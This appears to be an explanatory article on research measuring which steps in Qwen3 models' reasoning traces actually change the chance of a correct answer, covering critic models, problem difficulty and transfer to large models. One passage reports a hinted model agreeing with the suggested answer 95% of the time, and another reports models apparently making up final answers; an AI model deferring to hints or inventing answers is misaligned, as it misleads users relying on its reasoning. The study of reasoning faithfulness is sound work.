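In one trace for a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark, that the setup might be wrong and should be checked again, did not change the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer, which was correct. The second was about the coordinates of point A, one of which had the wrong sign. Identifying this error raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

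Both remarks look like checks, but only the second specifies what to check. This single example was chosen because it is striking, but it suggests why counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively" is a poor way to find useful reasoning.

The main data came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and thinking turned off. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of 180 problems, 30 from each of six sets ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2026. Du and colleagues treated each block of text between blank lines as a step and sampled 50 continuations from each step boundary. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

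Only about 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential. The share was even lower with thinking on, when traces had hundreds of steps. The other steps may still have helped, since ten steps that each add 5 percentage points can raise the chance of success from 40% to 90% without any one of them passing the threshold to count as consequential.

Du and colleagues then asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step from the text. They also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on the measured values. The scores below show how well each method ranked the 1.7-billion-parameter model's consequential steps above its other steps, on problems like those used to train the critics. The ceiling is below 1 because the measurements are noisy.

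| | Solutions with right answers | Solutions with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

Without training, even the best judge scored only about one-ninth of the ceiling. Training helped much more with wrong answers than with correct ones, possibly because wrong answers contain an easy clue. In failed solutions, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which suggests that the model sometimes made up an answer at the end.

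This result is a reason to be cautious about a language model's judgment of which steps mattered, including when researchers use such judgments to study reasoning. All the readers in the experiment were language models, so it doesn't show how well mathematicians would do.

It also doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant. A step's importance in this sense depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't in the text. A reader can see that 32 + 42 = 74 is valid and that the next line needs it. To know the step's advantage, the reader would also have to know how often this model gets the sum wrong, because the advantage is zero if it never does.

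### Harder problems have more decisive steps

Difficulty strongly affected the results. Solutions to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did so less often. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning on easy problems is largely superfluous. Some of it probably is, but a model that needs to write out the steps and reliably solves the problem that way would give the same result as one that doesn't need them. Distinguishing between the two requires stopping the model from writing the steps.

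The same caution applies to their most surprising result. They measured how often a model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onward. This share rose from 24% to 61% when they turned thinking on in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Without thinking, it was 25% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest. They conclude that thinking and size help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

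But the chance of success at the first step is the chance that the model will succeed if it can write the rest of its trace. GPT-5 would have an excellent chance of completing a list of 1,000 additions if it could write out its steps, but it would very probably fail if it had to answer at once. A high chance at the first step therefore shows that the model is reliable, not that it already knows the answer. The team also left out the longest thinking traces, about 19% of the total, which probably included many of the hardest attempts.

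In another test, the model does seem to have settled on its answer early when the prompt suggested one. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thinking on, 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one consequential step. With a hint, the model agreed with the suggested answer 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces had a consequential step.

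### From toy models to large ones

The best reason to expect toy results to carry over to large models is that they too can do only a limited number of steps internally before they need to write. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, a 12-layer model like those in the iGSM study has a depth of about 800. The deepest open reasoning models are only about 20 times as deep, although the largest have thousands of times as many parameters. A large model can therefore do more steps internally, but on a long enough problem it has to store results in its trace too. Swapped traces failed on long iGSM problems because they couldn't store those results, and a larger model would have the same difficulty on longer problems.

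This argument is about the need for correct intermediate results. It doesn't predict how often a large model will reach the right answer after an invalid step, which also depends on the kind of problem and whether the model can correct itself.

The best reason for doubt is that pretraining can reverse a result. In the maze study, small models trained from scratch did better with swapped logs than with correct ones, but the pretrained Qwen3-8B did not. Irrelevant traces may have damaged abilities that Qwen3-8B already had and the other models had never learned.

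The maze comparison changed model size and pretraining together, so it can't show which caused the reversal. The largest model it tested had 8 billion parameters. Repeating it with a leading commercial model would require access to the model's training and its raw traces, which only its developer has.
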